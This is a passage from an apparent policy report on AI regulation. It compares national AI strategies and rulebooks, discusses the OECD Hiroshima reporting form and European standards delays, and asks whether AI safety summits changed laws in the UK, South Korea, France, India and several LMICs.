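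### The Hiroshima reporting form

In February 2025, the OECD launched a common reporting form for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers. The G7 had asked the OECD to develop a way of monitoring the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The form's questions follow the code's 11 actions and cover subjects such as risk assessment and incident reporting, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD publishes the answers in full, so a regulator in Ghana can read them for free.

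When the OECD launched its reporting framework for the G7 Hiroshima AI Code, thirteen companies promised to file reports (Digital Policy Alert, *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, 2025). Six were American, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, seven were Japanese, and none came from an LMIC. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analysed reports from 20 organisations, and the OECD now counts 25 organisations in the first round. Only organisations based in a jurisdiction that meets at least one of the OECD's conditions can submit the form.

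No government is known to accept the Hiroshima form in place of its own. The OECD states that it does not verify what organisations write, and that filing a report does not amount to compliance with other frameworks or equivalence to them. A company that must file in three countries and also fills in the Hiroshima form therefore completes four forms, although it can probably reuse some answers.

A regulator would have good reason to hesitate before accepting unverified answers, but it could accept the form for basic facts, such as who in the company is responsible for safety, and ask for separate evidence on the rest. The OECD launched a revised version of the form in June 2026 and asked for reports by 1 September so that it could include them in its next review (OECD, 2026). More consistent answers would make the form more useful to regulators, but only a government could change its legal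 status.

### What the summits added

The dates leave little room for the summits to have started this work.

| Work | Started | Connection to the summits |
|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | 2017 | None at the start |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Project approved in 2020 | None; published a month after Bletchley |
| US–Singapore crosswalk | Published October 2023 | None known; published before Bletchley |
| Hiroshima reporting form | G7 request in 2024 | Launched three days before the Paris summit; promoted in New Delhi |
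| Singapore's proposed testing standard | 2026 | Possible, through the testing network |

The summits gave the Hiroshima form some publicity. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) describes a session on the form that the OECD hosted with Japan's communications ministry, Infosys and others in New Delhi during the week of the summit. The hosts presented the form there to officials from countries outside the G7, but there is no evidence that any of those countries changed a filing requirement afterwards.

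Singapore's proposal is the most plausible case of a summit helping to produce a standard. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found that most members of SC 42 lacked the institutes' deep technical knowledge of AI, and that the institutes had played little part in its work. Two years later, Singapore, which had led joint tests in the network, proposed a testing standard. But IMDA and EnterpriseSG say that the proposal builds on Singapore's own tools, including AI Verify, which is older than the summits. They do not mention the summits or the joint tests.

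The standards bodies ISO, the IEC and the ITU also held their own summit in December 2025, which drew more than 300 participants from 65 countries, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia. It was separate from the governments' summit series, so any later progress on standards could be due as much to this meeting as to the New Delhi summit.

### The delay in Europe

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards for the EU's AI Act through a joint committee called JTC 21, even though many international standards already exist. The committee considers international standards for adoption, but its job is to support EU law, which those standards do not always fit. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, mainly helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, while the Act requires companies to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights.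 JTC 21 has therefore been drafting a separate European standard on quality management.

The European Commission asked for the standards in 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which the committee missed. In November 2025, the Commission cited the delay as one reason for proposing to postpone some of the Act's duties. In July 2026, ILNAS counted 17 published standards and 34 projects still under way.

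The delay to the European standard makes the EU AI Act harder for other countries to copy. A parliament can easily copy the duty to make AI "robust", but without the standard neither companies nor the regulator will know which test to use to show compliance. The country could wait for Europe, accept ISO/IEC 42001 in the meantime or write its own test. Writing its own test is the most likely to create a regulatory silo, because developers would already have prepared for that test by the time the European one arrived. There is little evidence yet of which option governments are choosing, and the delay might help some of them by giving them time to decide whether the European model suits them.

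Countries that wait will also have had little say in what they adopt. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, only three of which are LMICs: North Macedonia, Serbia and Türkiye. That is a ratio of 0.13, lower than for SC 42 or any summit text with LMIC signatories for which the ratio is available. CEN-CENELEC's *Closing the Digital Standards Gap* warns that low participation in digital standards can lock developing countries into particular technologies and leave them less room to make their own policy. SC 42 is the better place for Brazil or Kenya to prevent this, because they can vote there and JTC 21 may adopt the resulting standards.

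## How far national AI policies and rules agree

The work a common standard could save depends on how much national rules differ. The UN's scientific panel called the rules fragmented without naming any laws that conflict. Several groups of researchers have compared the texts, and they find wide agreement on the goals of AI policy but much less on what developers must do.

### What 74 national strategies contain

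The broadest comparison covers national AI strategies, which set out governments' plans for AI. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 UN member and non-member states and found a strategy in 95. They excluded texts that were not public or not in English and counted updated versions separately, which gave them 74 national strategies from 2017 to 2025, plus three regional ones from the African Union, the EU and the Nordic-Baltic countries.

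The researchers read every strategy for its goals, its approaches (the means of reaching the goals) and its principles (the values to respect in doing so). They listed the recurring items, then reread each strategy and marked every item 1 if the strategy contained it and 0 if it did not.

Of the 74 strategies, 71 aim to support national AI research, 68 to promote ethical use of AI, and 61 to build capacity. Fifty-nine aim to make the country an AI leader, a shared goal that involves little cooperation. Only 23 set goals on human rights and 15 on national security. Fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation, so most give little indication of whether future laws will be compatible.

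A score of 1 can also cover very different policies. Spain and Egypt both score 1 for supporting research, but Spain's support rested partly on new university courses, while Egypt's strategy describes a coordinated platform for universities and industry. Strategies do not have the force of law, so a government's stated support for ethical AI does not require developers to file any documents.

The study's language rule affects its coverage of LMICs. The text mentions 11 exclusions for language, but the list of countries marks 20 strategies as non-English. Six of those 20 come from Latin America and the Caribbean, where only ten countries have a public strategy. If the list is right, the 74 strategies come from about 63 countries. Ethiopia and Rwanda are the only low-income countries among them.

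The study is better evidence that the strategies agree than that they have grown more alike over time. Faveri and Bhasin plotted how many strategies contained each item in each year, but 18 of the strategies date from 2019 and only three from 2017. An item can therefore seem to become more common just because more governments published strategies that year. They acknowledge this, but decided that percentages would also mislead because some years had so few texts. Of the 74 strategies, 51 appeared before 2023, and so before the first summit.

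African countries' AI strategies match their regional strategy more closely than those of EU or Nordic-Baltic countries do. Only two goals in the African national strategies are missing from the African Union's. EU countries agree with the European Commission on skills and regulation but pay less attention to diversity and inclusion. Nordic-Baltic countries share little with their regional strategy beyond broad values. The African result is based on few countries, because only 11 on the list have a public strategy in English. A long regional strategy that covers many subjects is also easier to match than a short one.

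### When agreement is shared silence

A short calculation turns these counts into a measure of agreement. Let *p* be the share of strategies that contain an item. Pick one strategy at random, put it back and pick again. The chance that both contain the item is *p*², and the chance that neither does is (1 − *p*)². Two strategies agree in either case, so the chance of agreement is:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*)

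Research appears in 71 of 74 strategies (*p* is about 0.96), and two strategies agree on it 92% of the time. Human rights appear in about 31% of strategies (*p* is about 0.31), and two strategies agree on them 57% of the time. That is close to the formula's minimum of 50%, which occurs when exactly half the strategies contain an item.

Most of the 57% is also silence. The table splits each figure into its two parts.

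| Item | Strategies with it | Both have it | Neither has it | Agreement | Agreement without shared silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for research | 71 | 92% | 0% | 92% | 92% |
| Ethical use | 68 | 84% | 1% | 85% | 85% |
| Building capacity | 61 | 68% | 3% | 71% | 70% |
| Human rights goals | 23 | 10% | 47% | 57% | 18% |
| National security goals | 15 | 4% | 64% | 68% | 11% |

Agreement on national security scores almost as high as agreement on building capacity, although 59 of the 74 strategies have no national security goal. Two governments that both leave it out count as agreeing, even if one has covered AI in a separate defence strategy and the other has never considered AI's role in national security. They could later write incompatible rules.

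The last column gives the share of pairs in which both strategies have the item, counting only pairs in which at least one does. This share equals *p*/(2 − *p*). *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) uses the same idea, known as Jaccard similarity, to compare governments' public lists of the AI systems they use. If two registers both lack a field, such as the system's cost, that does not count as a similarity.

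Ignoring measures that two countries' policies both omit can also be a mistake. Both governments may have considered licensing AI developers and rejected the idea, which is a real agreement and spares developers some work. To tell a decision from an oversight, researchers have to study what policies omit as carefully as what they include.

### Eleven rulebooks in 2024

Digital Policy Alert, a Swiss-based project that tracks digital regulation, made the main early comparison of actual and proposed AI rules. *The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) starts from the OECD's five AI principles, which many governments had already endorsed, and compares what governments that share them require in practice.

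The team went through 11 rulebooks paragraph by paragraph. As Fritz and Giardini (2024), in *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles*, explain, the texts came from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea and the United States, so three of the seven jurisdictions were LMICs. The team sorted the provisions into 74 types of requirement and matched each type to an OECD principle. It found differences on three layers:

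1. **Priorities.** Over 40% of the requirements in the EU's AI Act concern accountability. China devotes over 30% of its requirements to fairness, more than any of the others.
2. **Requirements.** Governments pursue the same principle by different means. For transparency, some give people a right to information, some require companies to publish it, and some require watermarks on AI-generated content.
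3. **Details.** Even governments that choose the same requirement define it differently. Several require watermarks, for example, but on different types of content.

Fritz and Giardini (2024) compared 74 requirements across seven jurisdictions in *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle*. Only three appeared in all seven: data protection, non-discrimination and disclosure of technical documentation. Over a third appeared in only one or two.

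The three shared requirements are the ones the company with the loan-scoring program would care about most. It could reasonably start with one technical file and one test for discrimination, but differences in the third layer would soon cause problems. China's rules against discrimination require providers of generative AI to prevent ethnically discriminatory content, and providers of recommendation algorithms to prevent price discrimination. The EU's rule requires developers of high-risk systems to check their training data for bias. Testing whether the program rejects too many women would help the company comply with the EU's rule but do little to help it comply with either of China's.

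The contrast with the 74 strategies comes partly from the method. A study will find more agreement if it checks whether texts support "ethical AI use" than if it sorts their provisions into 74 types, because texts can share that general aim and still contain different provisions. Neither result is wrong, but the more detailed one is closer to what a compliance department deals with.

The 2024 comparison also mixed laws with non-binding texts. Giardini and Fischer (2024), in *AI Transparency and Explainability*, point out that the American texts included a blueprint for an AI bill of rights and a voluntary risk framework. The Argentine, Brazilian, Canadian and South Korean texts were bills. President Trump revoked the American executive order in January 2025, Canada's bill lapsed the same month, and Brazil's is still in committee. South Korea passed its bill, and the law took effect in January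 2026.

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) tried to avoid this mixture by selecting texts with legally binding requirements from five of the same jurisdictions and comparing them on 11 measures, such as sanctions and public consultation. It still had to include the Canadian and Brazilian bills and the revoked American order, so only two of its five texts, from the EU and China, are in force today. Digital Policy Alert still tracks new rules in the G20 countries daily, according to Tech Policy Press' *Global Digital Policy Roundup July 2026* (2026), but it does not seem to have repeated the full comparison.

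### What the rules required in July 2026

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent measurement, but it covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. It examines 19 countries and territories and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier AI developer. Six are LMICs: Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa.

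The team looked for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. It found 382 provisions in 101 documents, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. The team also recorded 205 confirmed absences, where it completed a predefined search for a subject and found nothing. These records partly resolve the ambiguity of missing entries, because readers can tell a country without a rule from one that nobody examined.

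Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have provisions on at least three of the four subjects, but only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of those 85, and half of the jurisdictions have none of their own. Schwab and colleagues conclude that these governments "converge on form, but diverge on force". The six LMICs show how far force can vary:

| Country | Subjects covered | Legal position |
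|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4 | Binding rules on courts, elections and crime; a general AI bill in committee |
| India | 4 | Mostly guidance; one binding instrument |
| Kenya | 4 | A strategy, a code of practice and a bill; nothing binding |
| Nigeria | 2 | A bill only |
| Peru | 1 | A binding criminal law |
| South Africa | 0 | A draft policy, withdrawn in April 2026 |

Nigeria shows why strategies are a poor guide to law. Faveri and Bhasin cite its 2024 strategy as an example of the shared commitment to ethical AI, but Nigeria has no binding rules for developers of general-purpose models on any of the four subjects. Kenya has the same coverage as the EU on paper, but most of it depends on a bill that may not pass.

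Laws can also differ in which models they cover. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, although the developer may argue otherwise. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and the model must also meet two other conditions. A developer that used 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's extra duties, but its model would fall outside the Korean category. Most of the other jurisdictions describe the technology in words, and these descriptions are harder to align than numerical thresholds.

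A rule's legal status doesn't always show how much effect it has, and a count of binding provisions would miss the influence of non-binding guidance. The study includes no binding instrument from Japan, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Another expert said that in Chile, a consumer agency's recommendation was enough to make chatbots on commercial websites identify themselves as AI.

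The study has other limits, which its authors acknowledge. They chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages do not represent the world as a whole. They based their four subjects partly on the EU's AI Act, which makes the EU's coverage look more complete. They also left out the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, so the study cannot show whether there is a regulatory silo between them.

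Poorer countries are also harder to study. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026) assembled 242 laws and policy documents from 68 jurisdictions to build a search tool. Of these, 95 came from four North American jurisdictions and 13 came from 11 African ones. Sloane and Wüllhorst (2025), in *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation*, analysed 129 regulations, enacted or not, from Europe, the United States and Canada, so they included almost no LMICs. Nobody can yet say with much confidence how compatible the rules of Ghana and Bangladesh are, for example.

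None of these comparisons measures regulatory silos directly, because the similarity of two countries' laws does not determine whether they accept the same forms and test reports. The OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* gives a more optimistic picture than the comparisons of rulebooks, finding that the risk-management frameworks it examined follow similar steps. But this does not show that regulators in different countries would accept the same documents. A direct study would submit the documents a developer prepared for one country to a regulator in another and record what that regulator rejected.

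### What divergence costs

Claims about the cost of divergence are common, and few of them rest on data about divergence itself.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Complying separately with several sets of rules duplicates work | Data from 15 organisations, all in Canada |
| Strict digital rules burden small firms most | Measured for the EU's data-protection law |
| The EU's AI Act adds up to 17% to the cost of a system | A 2021 forecast for one law |
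| Companies leave countries because rules diverge | A few cases, with other possible causes |
| Small countries lose bargaining power | Reasoning, without measurements |

In Canada, *SCITUS* (2026) studied ten public bodies and five companies that had to deal with several sets of rules, usually four. Assessing one AI system of medium complexity took them 192 to 256 hours. They wrote three to five sets of documents, which shared 60–70% of their content but used different structures and terms. Those that needed outside experts paid $45,000 to $75,000 per system. The organizations also missed 15% of the requirements on average, so the duplication may have made the systems less safe as well as more expensive.

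These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much time interoperability could save. Suppose each of four jurisdictions takes 56 hours, the middle of the range, and 65% of the work is the same in all four. Doing the common part once takes about 36 hours and the local parts take about 20 hours each, so the total is roughly 115 hours instead of 224. The saving is about half, a little more than in the earlier example of the loan-scoring company. The calculation assumes that time depends on the amount of text, but the local parts may well be the hardest. *SCITUS* also proposes its own common framework, which is a reason to emphasise the burden. In addition, four governments within Canada are much more alike than Brazil and Viet Nam.

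The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, reduced technology firms' profits by 2.1%, according to research reviewed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Firms stored 26% less data, but their production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6% because data is a small part of those costs. According to the review, the firmest finding is that small firms paid more and large ones gained from the weaker competition.

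However, the GDPR replaced different national laws with a largely common one. Small firms' losses therefore came from a demanding law that applied across the whole EU, so harmonising AI rules would not by itself protect a start-up in Nairobi or Lima. The content of each country's own law may help more. India's data-protection act reserves its heaviest duties for the largest companies, and the review recommends this approach as long as the government uses its powers for that purpose.

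Forecasts of the AI Act's compliance costs are less useful here. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats a 2021 estimate that compliance could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems. The 17% estimate is three years older than the final Act. Both figures also cover the cost of complying with only one law, which companies would have to pay even if every other country copied that law word for word. The first paper adds that complying in several jurisdictions would raise the percentage, but it does not measure by how much.

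ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) and Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) likewise link differing rules to higher compliance costs without giving figures. The latter's more original point is that if each country keeps its data at home, a developer must either train on less data and accept a less accurate system, or pay to train separately in several places. This would probably hurt small countries most, because a model trained only on one small country's loan records has few examples to learn from.

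The burden may be fairly light for some developers. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that a company can offer the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, since it has already paid to build the model, which is the expensive part. Frontier models are an exception under this argument, because rules on reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model itself. Even paperwork can be expensive for a small company that sells one program in six countries, because it has little revenue to cover its lawyers' fees.

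### Small markets and weak bargaining power

Fritz and Giardini argue in ProMarket that divergent rules may lead companies to give up whole countries. Their reasoning is sound, because the cost of complying does not shrink with the population. To illustrate with invented revenue figures, suppose the loan-scoring company spends $60,000 to comply in each country and earns $2 per application. A country with 500,000 applications a year brings in $1 million, but one with 20,000 brings in only $40,000, so the company stays out. If the smaller country accepted a test report from abroad and the cost fell to $30,000, the company would make a small profit there in the first year.

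Local companies may welcome the absence of a foreign competitor, but a Rwandan company that wants to expand into Uganda and Zambia faces the same fixed costs as that competitor and usually has less money to pay them.

The evidence that companies leave markets is thin. Fritz and Giardini mention that Meta delayed its AI tools in the EU, OpenAI left China in 2024, and Apple removed generative AI apps from its Chinese store and held back its own AI in Europe. China and the EU are among the largest markets in the world, so these cases are weak evidence of what companies do in small ones. The companies may also have been responding more to one strict law, or to relations between the United States and China, than to differences between laws. Meta and Apple both brought their AI features to the EU in 2025. A survey of which AI products are unavailable in small LMICs, and why, would be much better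 evidence.

Lost bargaining power is the least studied of these problems and could be the most important for LMICs. The governments in the study by Schwab and colleagues have to regulate models from companies that they can neither license nor tax. If Kenya alone required a safety test in Kiswahili, a large developer might ignore the rule or withdraw. If Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda required the same test, a developer that refused to comply would risk losing access to more than 170 million people. The three countries would lose this advantage if each required a different test, even a good one. Schwab and colleagues also point out that most of these governments describe the models they cover loosely, which leaves them without precise definitions to align if they want to act together.

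### The case for different rules

Some writers think governments should accept the differences. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that fragmentation "is not a failure", because the rules that matter will come from the places where people use AI, such as banks and hospitals. Bank and hospital regulators do need different rules, but this mostly supports variety between sectors. It does not explain why two bank regulators should ask for the same evidence in different formats. The article also predicts that companies that learn to navigate the differences will do well, and those are likely to be companies with large legal departments.

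Local needs are a stronger argument for letting national rules differ. LaForge, Muggah and Seiler reviewed around 500 AI safety regulations and guidelines for *Bridging the AI Governance Divide*. They warn of risks, possibly including the loss of homegrown AI, when countries with different social conditions and weaker infrastructure adopt rules that others designed mainly for the Global North. Turobov and colleagues point out that rules written for formal companies do not fit South-East Asia's 117 million informal workers. For example, a lending rule might require a bank to explain its decision by reference to the applicant's payslips, which would help an office worker in Munich but not a street vendor in Manila who has no payslips.

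Different rules also let governments learn from one another. Giardini and Fritz, who did much to document the divergence, see it partly as an opportunity. They suggest that a government planning a right to information could borrow Brazil's precise list of what companies must disclose and South Korea's procedure for requesting it. India's guidelines propose a national database to which companies can report incidents without fear of a penalty, while most legal reporting duties rely on some threat. Either approach could produce more reports, and governments can compare them only if different countries try each one.

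Governments are running many experiments, but they can learn from them only if someone measures the results, which the UN's panel found is rare. Small LMICs have the least money for such studies, but they could use other countries' findings if these were public and comparable.

Agreeing too early is also risky. Between 2023 and 2026, governments wrote many of the rules that Schwab and colleagues studied, with models in mind that are now well behind the best. If all 20 jurisdictions had adopted one definition in 2023, they would all have to amend it now, and a single government could delay the change.

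Supporters of common rules and supporters of local rules disagree less than their language suggests. Fritz and Giardini call a universal rulebook neither realistic nor desirable, and people who argue for local rules rarely want companies to report the same information several times. Kenya and Germany could accept the same report of how often a loan program wrongly rejects women, and still set different limits on that error rate. Kenya could also ask for an extra test on borrowers who are paid through their phones, which would add one test for the company and suit the way Kenyans earn money.

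## Whether the summits changed national laws

No official record of the laws below cites a summit as the reason for a binding duty on developers. The closest case is South Korea, whose AI law gives a legal basis to a safety institute that the country's president had announced at a summit. If the summits had a large influence on national law, it should be visible by now in the drafts and official explanations of new AI rules.

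### The four hosts

Any effect of the summits on national law should be strongest in the host countries. A host government spends months preparing, and its ministers would look foolish if they urged other countries to act but did nothing themselves.

| Host | When the work began | Legal position in late 2026 | Summit given as a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (2023) | Sector-by-sector policy of 2021 and 2022 | No law on frontier AI | There is no law to give one |
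| South Korea (2024) | First bill in July 2020 | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Not in the ministry's announcement |
| France (2025) | European Commission proposal in April 2021 | EU AI Act, with some duties delayed | Not in the Act |
| India (2026) | Data-protection law of August 2023 | No general AI law; guidelines and labelling rules | Only for the guidelines |

Britain had settled on its approach to regulating AI before it hosted a summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces that approach to a national strategy in 2021 and a policy paper in July 2022, which asked existing regulators to oversee AI in their own sectors and to prefer guidance over new duties. A House of Lords committee had already suggested a summit in 2018.

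For a while, the Bletchley summit seemed likely to lead to a binding UK law. Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* reports that lawyers widely expected a bill requiring leading developers to submit their models for safety assessment, which the companies had agreed to do voluntarily. The Labour Party then won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the most powerful models. Such a law would have been the clearest example of a summit promise becoming a legal duty, but no government has introduced it. DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) notes that the legislation planned in May 2026 included no AI bill.

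In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, using a cybersecurity bill already in Parliament. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that the British government had also proposed a clause to let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any duty to report incidents, and pointed out that the AI Security Institute still depends on companies' goodwill for access to new models.

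On 6 December Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law that would regulate frontier AI or require independent testing before release. He argued that no country could pass such a law alone and that Britain might lose access to the best models if it tried (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). International coordination should solve this kind of problem, but three years after Bletchley, a senior minister in the country that started the summits still considered it unsolved.

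South Korea has an AI law, but its parliament began work on it long before the Seoul summit. A member first proposed an AI bill in July 2020, and parliament merged 19 bills into one and passed it in December 2024, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When the science ministry announced the vote, it cited the 2023 US executive order and the EU's AI Act as examples of what leading countries were doing, but it did not mention the summit that South Korea had co-hosted seven months earlier.

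The Seoul summit may have influenced the part of the Korean law that sets out a legal basis for the work of the country's AI safety institute. President Yoon Suk Yeol announced plans for the institute at the summit in May 2024. It opened that November, and the law passed a month later. Comparing the bills from before the summit with the later ones would show whether the institute appeared in them only afterward. Even if it did, this clause does not reduce developers' paperwork.

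The main AI law in France is the EU's. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, five weeks after the Bletchley summit. Between the summit and the agreement, France, Germany and Italy, which had just endorsed the Bletchley declaration, argued that codes of conduct should replace binding rules for the large models that other AI products build on. They lost most of that argument, so the EU's rules for these models passed despite opposition from France, which later hosted the Paris summit.

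The Paris summit may even have encouraged deregulation. On its final day, 11 February 2025, the American vice-president criticised European regulation in a speech at the summit, and the European Commission adopted a work programme that dropped a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. The timing is only weak evidence of a link, because officials must have written the programme earlier, and the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the directive. Still, a summit could spread deregulation as easily as regulation, and counting only new legal duties would miss this effect.

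India has no general AI law. Its government published voluntary guidelines in November 2025 and presented them as a milestone ahead of its own summit, which probably influenced their timing. India's binding rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 20 February 2026, the day the New Delhi summit closed. These rules do not appear to be an effect of the summit, because the government had published a draft four months earlier in response to deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of people), and the New Delhi declaration contains no request to label content.

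### LMICs inside and outside the early summits

Brazil attended the Bletchley summit, but its AI bill predates the summit by six months. The president of the Senate introduced the bill in May 2023, after a commission of legal experts did the preparatory work in 2022. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and it is still in committee in the lower house. *AI Watch*, a guide to national rules by the law firm White & Case, calls its enactment uncertain.

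Nigeria also attended the Bletchley summit. Its House of Representatives combined four AI bills, which passed their second reading in December 2024. Okolo and Raji examined one of them, a 2023 bill to control how people use AI. It requires risk assessment and sets penalties, but it has no risk levels like those in the EU's AI Act and omits the OECD's principle of sustainable and inclusive growth. The bill does not seem to closely copy either text, and Okolo and Raji do not link it to Bletchley.

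Among LMICs, Kenya is the most promising place to look for an effect. Its first AI bill, from 2023, would have created a professional society for robotics and AI and required licences for both technologies, an approach that critics found narrow. A newer bill overlaps much more with the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, including on safety tests and incident reports. Between the two bills, Kenya attended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and joined the network of safety institutes. But the EU also passed its AI Act in those years, and Kenya's drafters could have found the same ideas there. Drafting notes, or an interview with the officials who worked on the newer bill, might show whether the summits influenced it.

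Two LMICs that attended neither Bletchley nor Seoul, Kazakhstan and Viet Nam, now have general AI laws in force. Kazakhstan's president signed its law in November 2025, and Viet Nam's National Assembly passed its own a month later. At least six of the ten LMICs that attended Bletchley had no general AI law in the latest records: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Türkiye.

Countries' political systems explain the difference in pace better than summit attendance does. Governments in Kazakhstan and Viet Nam face little opposition in parliament, while Brazil's bill has to pass two chambers that the government does not control. The difference therefore doesn't show that attending a summit slows a country's lawmaking.

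The pattern is similar in South-East Asia. The *Policy Tracker* of the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, reports that in September 2026 Thailand was consulting companies on a draft AI law, Malaysia was working on a bill, and Indonesia was preparing a presidential regulation. Only Indonesia had attended the Bletchley summit, yet it was no further along than the other two.

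### One loan program under five sets of rules

The table shows how five sets of rules would classify the loan-scoring program from the earlier example, and what the company would have to prepare. Four are laws, and the fifth, Nigeria's, is a bill.

| Rules | How they classify the program | Main work for the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk, because the Act names credit scoring | Risk management, technical file, checks on data, human oversight | Duties for high-risk systems delayed |
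| South Korea's AI Basic Act | High-impact if it significantly affects people's rights; loan assessments are on the list | Plans for risk, explanation and user protection; human oversight; records | In force; government planned to defer fines for at least a year |
| Viet Nam's AI law | High, medium or low risk, which the provider decides first | Classification file and, above low risk, notice to the ministry | In force since March 2026 |
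| Kazakhstan's AI law | Depends on its risk category | Depends on the category; owners, operators and users all have duties | In force since January 2026 |
| Nigeria's 2023 bill | No risk levels | Risk assessment and mitigation | Not passed |

A company could reuse much of its EU compliance file in South Korea. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists loan assessments alongside employment decisions. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes duties to document safety measures and arrange human supervision, both of which the EU also requires. A description of the training data or a test for discrimination could go into both files with small changes.

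The company would still have to meet different requirements in Korea and the EU. The Korean government's draft rules, described in the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), require the company to publish its main safety measures on its website, name the person who supervises the system and keep the records for five years. The EU requires companies to keep technical files for ten years, formally declare that the system conforms to the EU's AI Act and enter many high-risk systems in a public database. The EU's technical files have no exact equivalent of the Korean plan for protecting users.

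It may be unclear who has to do this work. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports complaints in Seoul in November 2026 that the law left companies unsure who had which duties. If a Korean bank adapts the loan program and offers it to customers, the bank and the developer might both prepare the same documents, or each might leave them to the other.

The Korean draft contains a useful way to reduce such duplication. If a company has already taken the same or similar measures under another law, such as South Korea's medical-products law, the regulator treats its duties under the AI law as fulfilled. The draft does not offer the same treatment to companies that have complied with the EU's Act or Viet Nam's law, so a European company that makes software for lenders could still have to repeat the work in South Korea.

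One core file could therefore be the starting point for all five, and it would probably cover much of what Nigeria's bill requires. It would not be enough in any of the other four. The company would also have to check each country's definition of AI, because White & Case found that definitions vary and some countries have no comprehensive one. A simple formula that gives points for income and past repayments might fall under one law and outside another.

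### Where the similarities come from

The best-known explanation for similar laws in different countries is the Brussels effect, which works in two ways, neither of which requires governments to attend a meeting. A company that must meet EU rules to sell in Europe may apply them everywhere, because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Legislators abroad may also copy the EU's text, sometimes because their own exporters already comply with it.

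The Brussels effect fits South Korea only in part. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the law as following the EU and the US state of Colorado. But the first Korean bill appeared nine months before the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, so the EU proposal cannot have started the process, although the Commission had set out its general plans by then. South Korea also left out one of the EU law's most distinctive features, its bans on certain AI practices. APC, a network of civil-society groups, complained that the Korean law bans none.

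When the EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026) reported that Korean companies expected little extra effect at home, where they already had to follow a Korean law. Exporters still had to prepare for the EU rules. The EU's market can therefore change how Korean companies behave without changing Korean law.

The Brussels effect may also bring poorer countries rules that don't suit them. Okolo and Raji cite critics who add that these countries may lack the capacity to enforce European rules. For example, a government could copy the requirement for a technical report on every high-risk system, but have only two officials to read hundreds of reports. Companies would pay to write the reports, but the people affected by these systems, such as borrowers, would gain little protection.

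The OECD principles are another rival explanation, and the wording of the Korean law supports it. The OECD defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that can influence "physical or virtual environments", with varying "autonomy and adaptiveness". The Korean law, in CSET's translation, describes a system that infers predictions, recommendations and decisions affecting "the real and virtual environment", with varying "autonomy and adaptability". The match is too close to be a coincidence. The OECD added adaptiveness to its definition only in November 2023, so the Korean drafters probably worked from the revised version.

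The drafters may have taken the definition from the EU's AI Act, though, because White & Case notes that the EU based its own definition on the OECD's. Shared wording can show that two texts are related, but not which text the drafters copied. The summits are easier to rule out as the source, because the Bletchley declaration doesn't define an AI system.

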